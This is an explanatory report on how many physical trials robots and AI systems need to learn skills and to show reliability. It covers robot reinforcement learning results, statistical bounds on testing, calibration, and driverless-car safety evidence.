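# How much physical experimentation AI systems need before their predictions become reliable

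## What counts as an experiment, and what makes a prediction reliable?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can learn about the physical world in four ways: by acting in it and recording what happens, by using measurements that people or other machines have already made, by running simulations, or by reasoning from established facts. These methods differ greatly in the time and equipment they need. Robot arms wear out and chemical reactions can take hours, while a simulation runs as fast as the computer allows and reasoning needs no apparatus. Researchers in robotics and laboratory science face the practical question of how much physical experimentation a system needs before its predictions become reliable, and AI forecasters disagree about the answer.

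Researchers in these fields use words like "experiment" and "reliable" in different senses, so this section defines them using one example, a robot arm that has to push an electrical plug into a socket. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained such an arm. It started about 15 centimetres from the socket, two cameras on its wrist supplied images, and a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. After one recorded demonstration and eight minutes of practice, the arm inserted the plug in all 50 test attempts.

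### Trials, observations, interventions and simulations

A **trial** is one physical attempt or measurement whose result the system can learn from. Experimenters decide where each trial starts and stops. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a paper on robot learning, a plug trial starts with the plug already in the gripper, succeeds when the plug is fully seated, and lasts at most 190 control steps. An Ethernet trial starts with the connector on the table, so the robot must first pick it up, and lasts at most 300 steps. Each counts as one trial, although the robot has more to learn in the Ethernet task.

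An **observation** is data recorded without the system changing anything, such as a photograph of the socket or a video of someone plugging in a lamp. An **intervention** is a deliberate change to one or more conditions to see what follows, such as shifting the plug two millimetres to the left and pushing again.

A system can learn some facts only by intervening. For example, if a robot arm's motors start to move it less far than the software commands, a photograph of the arm will look the same as before. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) proposes that the robot make test movements before starting the task, estimate the error from them, and correct every later command.

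Causes can sometimes be found without intervention. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Intervention and experiment*, discusses John Snow, who traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to contaminated water by mapping the affected households. Snow did not change anyone's water. The supply system had in effect already divided Londoners into those who received contaminated water and those who did not, and the division did not follow social class. Mikhalevich argues, against what she calls the received view, that an experiment needs control over confounding factors and that intervention is one of several ways to get it. If she is right, an archive of observations can answer causal questions when it happens to contain a clean comparison. The plug robot has the practical advantage of being able to set up the comparison itself.

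In a **simulation**, the system acts on a stand-in for the real thing, so even a million simulated insertions contain no trials in the sense used here. Whether computer experiments and thought experiments produce new knowledge about the world is contested, as *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* notes, but nobody disputes the relevance of experiments on the real thing. A simulator works out what its equations imply, so if they have the plug's friction wrong, every simulated insertion will too.

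### Learning by practice and learning beforehand

A robot's **policy** is the rule that turns what it senses into actions. **Reinforcement learning** trains a policy by trial and error, using a signal of success. At each step, the plug robot's policy takes in camera images and readings of the arm's position and forces, and outputs a small movement. A seated plug earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make movements that tend to lead to reward more likely. Later rewards count for less. Liu and colleagues multiply a reward's value by 0.97 for each step, so a success after 54 steps is worth about 0.19 and one after 99 steps about 0.05. That probably helps explain why their trained robot finished in 54 steps when the demonstration had taken 99. The method's weakness is that an untrained policy almost never seats a plug by accident, so most early attempts provide very little to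 learn from. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports a related caution from the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer: reinforcement learning does well where experiments are fast and essentially free, but physical experiments take time and money.

**Pretraining** is training on a large body of earlier data before the system learns a new task. Many current robot policies begin as language models, then learn to connect text with images, and finally learn to move a robot. In *GenPA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started instead with an image generator with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added a small component that outputs movements and trained the combined model on 1,808 demonstrations of 40 simulated tasks, or about 45 per task. The policy succeeded 99.10% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated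 tasks for robot arms. These demonstrations were in addition to the pictures from which the generator had already learned what objects look like and how instructions refer to them.

### Why a number of trials means little on its own

**Sample efficiency** is how much a system learns from a given number of trials or amount of data. Comparisons of it can be fair within a single study. Liu and colleagues gave an older method 20 demonstrations and the same eight minutes on the same plug task, and it scored 0 out of 50. Their own method is clearly more efficient on that task.

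Comparisons between studies are harder. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a policy that trained only in simulation, on a single hexagonal part, and then succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not encountered before. The two systems faced different tests, and this policy had practised in simulation, so its result doesn't show that the plug robot's eight minutes were unnecessary.

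The robot also started with more human knowledge about plugs and sockets than one demonstration provides. Liu and colleagues supplied software that steers the arm back towards the demonstrated path when it strays more than two centimetres, and they chose two points on the path from which the arm can recover when it gets stuck. Performance fell when they changed the distance thresholds.

The range of conditions also matters. In the test that produced 50 out of 50, nothing varied between attempts. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to three centimetres in either horizontal direction but kept the socket in place. Their method again did better than the older one, but the eight-minute figure comes from the version without variation. A count of trials is informative only if the reader knows the task, what the system started with, and how much the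 conditions varied.

### Reliability and how it breaks

**Reliability** is how often a system succeeds, or is right, over a stated range of conditions. For the plug robot the stated range is one socket and one starting position. (Showing that a system is reliable takes trials of its own, on top of those it learned from.)

Predictions that people will act on also need **calibration**, which means that stated confidence matches how often the predictions come true. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this condition for a robot as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the policy's confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. For example, 80% of the attempts given 80% confidence should succeed.

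A reliable predictor must be both accurate and calibrated over a stated range, and having one of these properties doesn't guarantee the other. A robot that succeeds half the time and always outputs 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which attempts to stop. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time and always outputs 100%, it is accurate but gives no warning of the remaining 5% of attempts, which fail.

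To measure calibration, researchers usually sort trials into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its success rate. If a bin holds 40 trials with an average confidence of 90% and 30 of them succeed, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of trials in each bin. Zollo and Zemel used 12 bins and 500 trials for each set of ten tasks. They judged that collecting enough data on real robots would be prohibitively expensive, so their results describe simulated robots.

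Both parts of reliability can fail under **distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions a system learned under and those it is used in. The policy from Deng and colleagues that scored 99.10% on LIBERO scored 83.79%, without retraining, on a version with changes to conditions such as cameras, lighting and layouts. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect more tightly by running 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated attempts. The two attempts in each pair had the same start and the same actions until one of them received a single change, such as a moved target or a shifted camera. Success fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and 20.8% to 56.1% of the attempts that had succeeded without the change failed with it, depending on the policy.

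It is hard to predict which changes will matter. In *Augmentron* (2026), a policy for a cup task on a physical robot succeeded in 86% of attempts in its original setting, 78% when a reflective steel surface replaced the wooden one, and 16% when the experimenters added irrelevant objects to the table. The policy that scores highest in familiar conditions is also not always the most robust. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best average on the unaltered tasks fell to 73.91% under altered conditions, while a model that had ranked below several others scored highest, at 85.31%.

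*VLAConf* (2026) found that its confidence estimates stayed informative in altered settings once the researchers had recalibrated them for each one. Recalibration means fitting the confidence estimates to known outcomes from the new setting, so somebody has to run attempts there first. Even after recalibration, a policy with a high success rate had a few failures with high confidence estimates under some lighting changes.

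### Skill without prediction

A robot can be good at inserting plugs without being able to predict what a plug will do. The plug robot's policy takes in images and outputs movements. Its training also fits an estimate of future reward, but that estimate is a single number, not a prediction of how the plug will tilt if the arm pushes harder.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can get better at acting while getting worse at predicting. They trained a language model to act in a text world of household tasks by rewarding it for predicting what it would observe next. Before training, it completed 11.48% of tasks at the first attempt, and 45.75% of its predictions were correct. Training on the true outcomes raised these figures to 37.30% and 57.00%. They then trained another copy on mismatched outcomes, taken from other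 moments in the same world. Only 27.25% of its predictions were correct, fewer than before training, but it completed 34.55% of tasks. Most of the gain in skill evidently came from something in the training other than better prediction; the trained models repeated themselves less and weighed more alternatives before acting.

One theoretical result seems to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that one can extract the model from its choices. The error in an extracted probability is at most √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where p is the true probability that an action leads to a given next state, n is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is how far its success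 rate may fall short of the best possible, as a fraction. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 51 sub-goals, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 5,001.

The two findings are compatible because the theorem assumes competence across many goals, in an environment with finitely many states that are all visible to the agent. Che and colleagues' agents failed at most of their first attempts, and the plug robot has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can extract a useful model from an agent that considers only immediate outcomes, even if the agent is optimal. Skill at a narrow task is therefore weak evidence of predictive knowledge, much weaker than skill across many long tasks.

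Good predictions are also weak evidence of skill. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of tests for robots that predict before they act, points out that many of these tests score the predictions without having the robot carry out the actions. A high score on such a test shows that the robot predicts well, but not whether it would succeed at the task.

### How many, how informative, how long

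People who say a system "learns fast" could mean that it needs few experiments, learns a lot from each one, or finishes each one quickly. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, distinguish these meanings for automated laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. If a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the best yield, the number of runs she needs depends on how well she, or the software, picks the next temperature to try.

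How much she learns from each run depends partly on its precision. If repeated runs at 80 °C scatter by several percentage points, a single run cannot distinguish 80 °C from 85 °C. Averaging n independent repeats shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, so a laboratory with twice the scatter needs four times as many runs for the same certainty. Volk and Abolhasani simulated a search over six variables and found that the software did worse as they added noise. They conclude that in many cases running experiments faster cannot make up for imprecision.

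Each run also takes a minimum amount of time. One system could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but took closer to 100 on the slower reactions because each reaction had to finish first. Better software for choosing temperatures would not have shortened those reactions.

The plug robot's eight minutes is a measure of time, so we can't tell from it how many attempts the robot made. Each attempt was marked only as a success or failure, so its outcome provided at most one bit of information, though the force readings during the attempt could provide much more.

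Forecasts of AI progress depend on these quantities because faster computers speed up reasoning and simulation far more than they speed up a chemical reaction. If accurate knowledge takes many slow trials, laboratories and robots will limit even very capable systems. Some forecasters expect a far more intelligent system to need only a few trials, in which case progress could be nearly as fast as computing allows.

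## How many trials does it take to show that a system is reliable?

A robot can learn a skill in fewer trials than it takes to show that the skill is reliable. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues trained robot arms on four tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice. Success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts, and with help from human operators it reached 100% on some tasks. Each final score comes from 10 test attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that an arm succeeds at least 99% of the time would take 299 test attempts without a failure.

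### A run without failures

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. It then succeeds n times in a row with probability (1−p)^n. If that probability is below 5%, a tester who sees n straight successes can reject the failure rate p, and every higher rate, with 95% confidence. The highest rate the tester cannot reject is the solution of

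(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For example, 300 attempts without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1%. The approximation is less accurate for short runs. For 10 attempts it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

| Attempts, all successful | Lowest reliability supported at 95% confidence |
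|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 50 | 94.2% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |
| 29,956 | 99.99% |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times as many trials. If one attempt fails, showing 99% reliability takes 473 attempts instead of 299. A system has to be much better than 99% reliable to have a good chance of passing the 299-attempt test. One that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has about a 74% chance.

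The formula does not include the difficulty of the task. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) derives bounds of this kind for robots that imitate demonstrations, and notes that the bounds do not depend on how many quantities describe the robot's state or on what it senses. A humanoid robot folding laundry therefore needs the same number of test attempts as an arm pushing a button.

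### What robot tests can show

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robotics studies base their success rates on a small number of real attempts, such as 20 to 40. Someone often has to put the objects back and record the outcome after each attempt. The plug robot succeeded in all 50 of its attempts, which is a number at the upper end of normal practice. That result supports a claim of about 94% reliability for one socket and one starting position.

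When some attempts fail, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the observed one. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% intervals for every possible result of 10 trials. Five successes are compatible with a true rate of 24% to 76%, and nine with a rate of 60% to 98%. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, recommends at least 100 attempts at a task before drawing conclusions about it. Even 100 attempts leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

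Comparing two systems takes even more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that a test needs about 356 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one. Stopping once the answer is clear can save up to about a third of the trials.

Small tests can easily suggest a difference that does not exist. On the rice task, Zhai and colleagues' basic method succeeded 10 times out of 10, while a version that also learned from human demonstrations succeeded 7 times out of 10. If the two versions were equally good and three of the 20 attempts failed, all three failures would come from the same version 21% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the demonstrations did harm.

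### Checking stated confidence

Testing calibration, or whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, requires its own trials. If a well-calibrated system makes n independent forecasts at 90% confidence, the share that come true will vary around 90% with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, so a margin of 5 percentage points requires n = 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.05², or about 140 forecasts. A margin of 1 point requires 25 times as many, nearly 3,500.

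Those 140 forecasts check only one level of confidence. Checking forecasts made at 50% to the same precision takes about another 385, because their outcomes vary more. Zollo and Zemel's 500 simulated attempts, sorted into 12 bins, average about 42 per bin, which gives a margin of roughly 9 points for forecasts made at 90%. Margins this wide make it hard to verify that calibration has improved. This is a practical problem for language models, whose confidence about experimental results is often poorly calibrated.

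**Conformal prediction** sets the width of each prediction interval from the system's past errors, so users don't need to trust the system's stated confidence. Suppose a model predicts the yields of chemical reactions, and a chemist has compared 19 of its predictions with measurements. The largest error was 12 percentage points, so she gives the next prediction a margin of 12 points on either side.

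If the new reaction is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. It will be the largest only one time in 20, so the interval contains the true yield with a probability of at least 95%. With 18 past cases, the guaranteed probability is only 18/19, or 94.7%, so 95% coverage needs at least 19. With 99 past cases, the chemist can use the 95th smallest error instead of the largest, so a few unusually bad predictions no longer set the interval's width.

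This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces intervals too wide to be useful. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of past cases the chemist might have collected, so if her 19 reactions happened to be easy ones, her intervals will be too narrow. For 13.5% of possible sets of 19 reactions, the true coverage is below 90%. To be 95% confident that intervals set by the largest past error will cover at least 95% of future cases, she needs 59 past cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. This is the same equation as for a run without failures, with a covered result in place of a robot's success.

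### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent or, for conformal prediction, only that their order carries no information. Robot trials often break these assumptions because, as *Physical AI* points out, they share equipment, an operator or one continuous run. Suppose a team makes 50 attempts in five sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the lighting differs from day to day. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 50 attempts provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

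What to count as one trial also depends on the claim. For a claim about objects the robot has never handled, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says to count objects, not attempts. Badithela and colleagues did this in one of their experiments. They tested the arm on 60 objects, trying each from five starting positions, and averaged the five scores for each object, so 300 attempts gave them 60 results.

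The formulas also assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, a system dependability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says that for cars this means the vehicle, its surroundings and the pattern of driving must all stay the same. If this assumption is applied strictly, testers have to start counting trials from zero after every software update.

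### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best-known case of a system whose failures are too rare to test for directly. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human drivers' rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

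Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. She and Kalra concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

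Companies have since collected most of their miles by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had on the same streets, a reduction of 95%. That works out to about 3 crashes instead of about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true rate is unlikely to be more than about 15% of the human rate. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent.

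Evidence took longer to become useful for rarer kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles. Only a later study, at 56.7 million miles, compared eleven types of crash separately. Insurance claims provide a check using different data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars produced 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population.

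Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the benchmark for human drivers counts deaths regardless of blame. One death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The national benchmark also poorly matches Waymo's mix of city streets, and the company advises against using national averages.

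Results for single cities can look more conclusive than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need nearly 14 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash to rule out, at 95% confidence, that its cars crash as often as human drivers do.

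The overall record is strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused far fewer injuries per mile than average human driving in the same areas. It is much weaker evidence about other conditions, since the comparison leaves out freeways and the cities in it have little snow. Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day. It also pools many versions of its software, because splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each. The result is therefore an average over past versions rather than a measurement of the one passengers ride with now.

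### Can simulation, staged tests or theory replace trials?

Engineers can open a bridge without first watching 299 lorries cross it safely, because they know how strong steel is and how much lorries weigh, and they trust the calculation. On this view, the 3/n bound is correct but rarely relevant, because it applies to someone who knows only the number of successes. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and mathematical modelling to road tests.

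Staged tests require fewer miles than ordinary driving because dangerous situations happen more often in them. On a test track, another car can cut in every few minutes. The testers then scale the number of crashes down to match how often drivers cut in on real roads. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and they estimated that it would crash about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously unknown dangerous situations.

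That result shows how well staged tests can expose a bad system. But a system this bad didn't need staged tests, because at that crash rate 1,000 miles of ordinary driving would produce at least one crash 95% of the time. Certifying a good system is harder, because the estimated crash rate depends on what the testers assume about traffic. If drivers cut in three times as often as the testers assume, the resulting crashes will also be three times as frequent as they estimate. The testers also learn nothing about situations they did not think to stage.

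Badithela and colleagues measured a similar limit for simulation. They ran a robot policy on real objects and on simulated copies of them, then used the average difference between the two sets of results to correct the results of hundreds of further simulations. With 60 real objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that getting the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials. In another experiment, the real and simulated results had a correlation of about zero, and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

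Better simulators would further reduce the number of real trials needed. With unlimited simulations and the best linear correction, the reduction is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. The correlation of 0.72 in the first experiment could therefore reduce the number by about half at best. A 99% reduction would require a correlation of 0.995, and the team would still need real trials to confirm that correlation.

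Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software would handle the mistakes that kill people now. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

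Knowledge of mechanism can save the most trials, and engineers can calculate how many with Bayes' rule. Suppose they have tried to identify every cause of failure in a robot arm. If their analysis is complete, failures are negligible, and if it has missed a cause, the arm fails on 1% of attempts. Engineers who begin with even odds need 219 straight successes to become 90% sure that the analysis is complete. If they have good reason to be 90% sure from the start, they save all of those trials, but going from 90% to 99% still takes another 239. That last step would take only 23 if a missed cause made the arm fail on 10% of attempts. Theory is therefore a better substitute for trials when the remaining doubts concern common failures than when they concern rare ones.

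The starting confidence also needs a basis, usually how often similar analyses have turned out to be right. Developers of driving software have a short record of this kind compared with bridge engineers. After its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, Waymo changed its software and said the fix was fully in place by 17 November 2025. A year later, the American road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). The inquiry does not establish that the fix failed, and a growing fleet could account for some of the later incidents.

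Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Even a perfect analysis of the driving software would not have predicted the assistant's mistake.

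## How much practice does a robot need to learn one skill?

Robots have taken between eight minutes and 25 hours of physical practice to learn a single skill. The difficulty of the skill explains only part of the difference. The plug robot, which learned in eight minutes, had only one starting position, while some robots that needed many hours had to handle objects lying anywhere in a wide area. Researchers also give robots different amounts of help and stop training at different levels of reliability.

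### How a robot learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning on a physical robot is a loop that repeats many times a second. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, in which a small robot moves an Atari joystick while a camera films the screen. The robot learned six games without demonstrations.

The camera records 30 frames a second. After every other frame, the software chooses one of 18 joystick actions, usually the one with the highest estimated value. An action's value is the total reward likely to follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. The software picks about 1.6% of its actions at random, because otherwise it might never try a good action that it had underrated.

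The software stores each frame, action and reward. After every fourth frame it draws 16 stored moments, of which 4 are the most recent and 12 are random, and adjusts its value estimates to bring them closer to a target:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹¹r₁₂ + γ¹²Q

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the rewards over the next 12 frames, γ is 0.99, and Q is the estimated value of the situation after those frames. Including Q lets the software learn from less than half a second of play without waiting for the game to finish. Early in training, Q is almost uninformative, so only the rewards carry information. With repeated updates, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it, such as the paddle movement that made a point possible in Pong.

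A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its software can't list every action and compare them. For most arms, engineers therefore train a policy alongside the value estimate, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards movements with high estimated values.

### Ways to save physical practice

The simplest way to reduce the practice a robot needs is to use each experience more than once. In Physical Atari, each of the 600,000 frames in a training run is used in about four updates on average. RLPD, an algorithm that many robot-arm systems build on, reuses its data much more. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran it with 20 updates per step of movement on a simulated task, placing a square nut over a peg. The policy took about 80,000 steps, over an hour of simulated movement, before it began to succeed. Doubling the updates to 40 per step did not clearly change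 the learning speed. On this task, at least, extra computing could not make up for a lack of informative experience.

Demonstrations give a robot examples of success from the start, and RLPD mixes them in equal parts with the robot's own attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) used this approach to teach a small humanoid robot to dribble a ball into a goal, with 50 demonstrations and a limit of 7,000 actions. Neither basic RLPD nor a policy that only imitated the demonstrations scored any goals.

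The robot's camera often lost sight of the ball, and basic RLPD had no memory of where it had been. Gao and colleagues added a **learned dynamics model**, which predicts how the situation will change, so that the policy could act on the ball's predicted position. The robot then scored nine goals during training. A version with a simpler memory scored four, but its run ended after 40 minutes instead of 62. At 40 minutes the scores were five and four, so most of the improvement may have come from having any memory at all. (Some systems also use a learned model to practise without moving, which is a form of simulation.)

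Human corrections can help too, but their timing matters. In one set of simulated runs, Ankile and colleagues had an operator take over whenever the arm struggled, from the start of training. After 12 hours, the policy had failed all 637 attempts it made alone. At a similar stage, a policy trained without an operator was succeeding 26% of the time. When the operator waited until the policy had begun to succeed, the policy reached 80% success after 210,000 steps instead of 250,000. Each arrangement had only one run, so the size of these effects is uncertain. On real arms, Zhai and colleagues found that human help improved sample efficiency by about 50%.

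More frequent feedback also makes each attempt more informative. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to compare two camera images and estimate how much progress the robot had made between them, so that the robot could be rewarded for progress as well as for finishing the task. The training labels came from the timing of successful videos. For example, if a task takes ten seconds, moving from the fourth second to the seventh covers half of the remaining six seconds, so the label is 50%. This reduced the practice needed on the new task, but the model had to be trained beforehand on over 4,000 hours of video of people and robots.

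### From months to minutes

Robots have been able to learn simple physical skills quickly for some time. PILCO, a method from 2011, fitted a model of how the equipment moved and used it to improve the control policy. Ankile and colleagues write that methods of this kind have learned to control a robot arm in a handful of trials. PILCO worked from a few measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, which are much easier to model than camera images.

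Learning to grasp from images took far more practice. Google's QT-Opt (2018) required months of robot time across a fleet of arms. Later systems needed much less practice on narrower tasks. DayDreamer learned a model from physical experience, then trained policies for walking, handling objects and navigation inside that model. According to Gao and colleagues, the four-legged robot in *A Walk in the Park* (2023) learned to walk forwards in 20 minutes.

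SERL, a set of software tools released in 2024, cut training time for some robot-arm tasks to a similar level. With 20 demonstrations per task, its robots took 20 minutes to learn to insert a circuit board and 31 minutes to learn to route a cable. HIL-SERL added live human corrections and was tested on harder tasks. Its robots took 1.25 hours to learn to press a cable into clips and about two hours to learn to fit each side panel of an IKEA shelf.

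The fall from months to minutes overstates the progress, because QT-Opt had to grasp many kinds of object, while SERL had to insert one board. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) also point out in *RL-100* that SERL and HIL-SERL typically restricted how the arm could move, for example by limiting rotation of the wrist. These limits make learning faster and safer, but they rule out tasks that require large changes of angle, such as pouring.

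### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues removed those restrictions and trained robots on eight tasks, including folding towels, unscrewing nuts and putting oranges into a juicer. The robots began by imitating an average of 126 demonstrations per task. The resulting policies succeeded 67.8% of the time.

The robots then practised in batches. After each batch, the software revised the policy using all the stored attempts, keeping a change only if it estimated from those attempts that the change would improve results. Researchers call this **offline** reinforcement learning because the policy stays fixed while the robot moves. This stage still took an average of 572 physical attempts and 6.8 hours per task, and raised success to 91.8%. In a final stage, the software updated the policy from the robots' newest attempts. After another 403 attempts and 5.3 hours per task, every test attempt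 succeeded.

Most of these policies were tested 50 times on each task, which supports a reliability of about 94% by the calculation in the previous section. One towel-folding policy succeeded 250 times in a row, which supports 98.8%. The juicing robot served visitors in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing.

Ankile and colleagues obtained much lower success rates on three tasks that require precise final movements from widely varying starting conditions: putting a pen into a holder, threading a nut onto a peg, and seating a rope in two clips. The pen has about one millimetre of clearance in its holder. Their arm started with 100 demonstrations per task, then made five rounds of 50 attempts, or 100 for the rope, in which an operator took over when the policy failed.

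| Task | Physical practice, including demonstrations unless noted | Final test | Help given | Starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug insertion (the robot from the first section) | 8 min, plus one demonstration | 50 of 50 | 1 demonstration, software that steers the arm back to the path | One |
| Cable clipping (HIL-SERL) | 1.25 h, plus demonstrations | Lei and colleagues describe HIL-SERL's success rates as perfect | 20 demonstrations, live corrections | Within 4 cm and 10° |
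| T-shaped block into a slot (Lei and colleagues) | 17.5 h, 1,684 attempts | 50 of 50 | 100 demonstrations, detailed reward formula | Anywhere in 55 × 60 cm, any angle |
| Towel folding (Lei and colleagues) | 24.5 h, 1,950 attempts | 250 of 250 | 400 demonstrations, a person marking success | Crumpled, anywhere in 42 × 40 cm |
| Pen into holder (Ankile and colleagues) | 1.5 h of movement, 350 attempts | 38 of 50 | 100 demonstrations, then corrections and further demonstrations | Pen in 15 × 30 cm at any angle, holder in 5 × 10 cm |
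| Nut onto peg (Ankile and colleagues) | 1.2 h of movement, 350 attempts | 36 of 50 | As for the pen | Nut in 25 × 46 cm at any angle, peg in 5 × 10 cm |
| Rope into two clips (Ankile and colleagues) | 4.1 h of movement, 600 attempts | 17 of 50 | As for the pen | Rope end along 41 cm, each clip in 41 × 23 cm |
| Scoring goals (Gao and colleagues) | 62 min, 7,000 actions, plus demonstrations | 5 of 5 | 50 demonstrations, resets by hand | Three ball positions in training, five in the test |
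| Six Atari games (Javed and colleagues) | 5.5 h per game | Average reward only | None | Fixed screen and joystick |

Javed and colleagues measured average reward in the Atari experiments, not success rate. They repeated each of the six games four or five times, and the robot improved consistently on all of them. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

### What the headline times leave out

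Researchers differ in what they count as practice time. SERL's 20 minutes includes resets, pauses and computing. The 1.5 hours that Ankile and colleagues report for the pen task counts only recorded movement, not the time an operator spends repositioning the pen and holder. One session of their rope task took about 5.2 hours from start to finish to collect 104 minutes of movement. At the same ratio, the pen practice would have taken about 4.5 hours.

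Gao and colleagues write that their robot learned to score reliably within 30 minutes, but the full training run lasted 62 minutes. Their 100% success rate comes from five goals in a single test run, which is only enough evidence for a reliability of at least about 55%. An operator had to put the robot and ball back after each training attempt.

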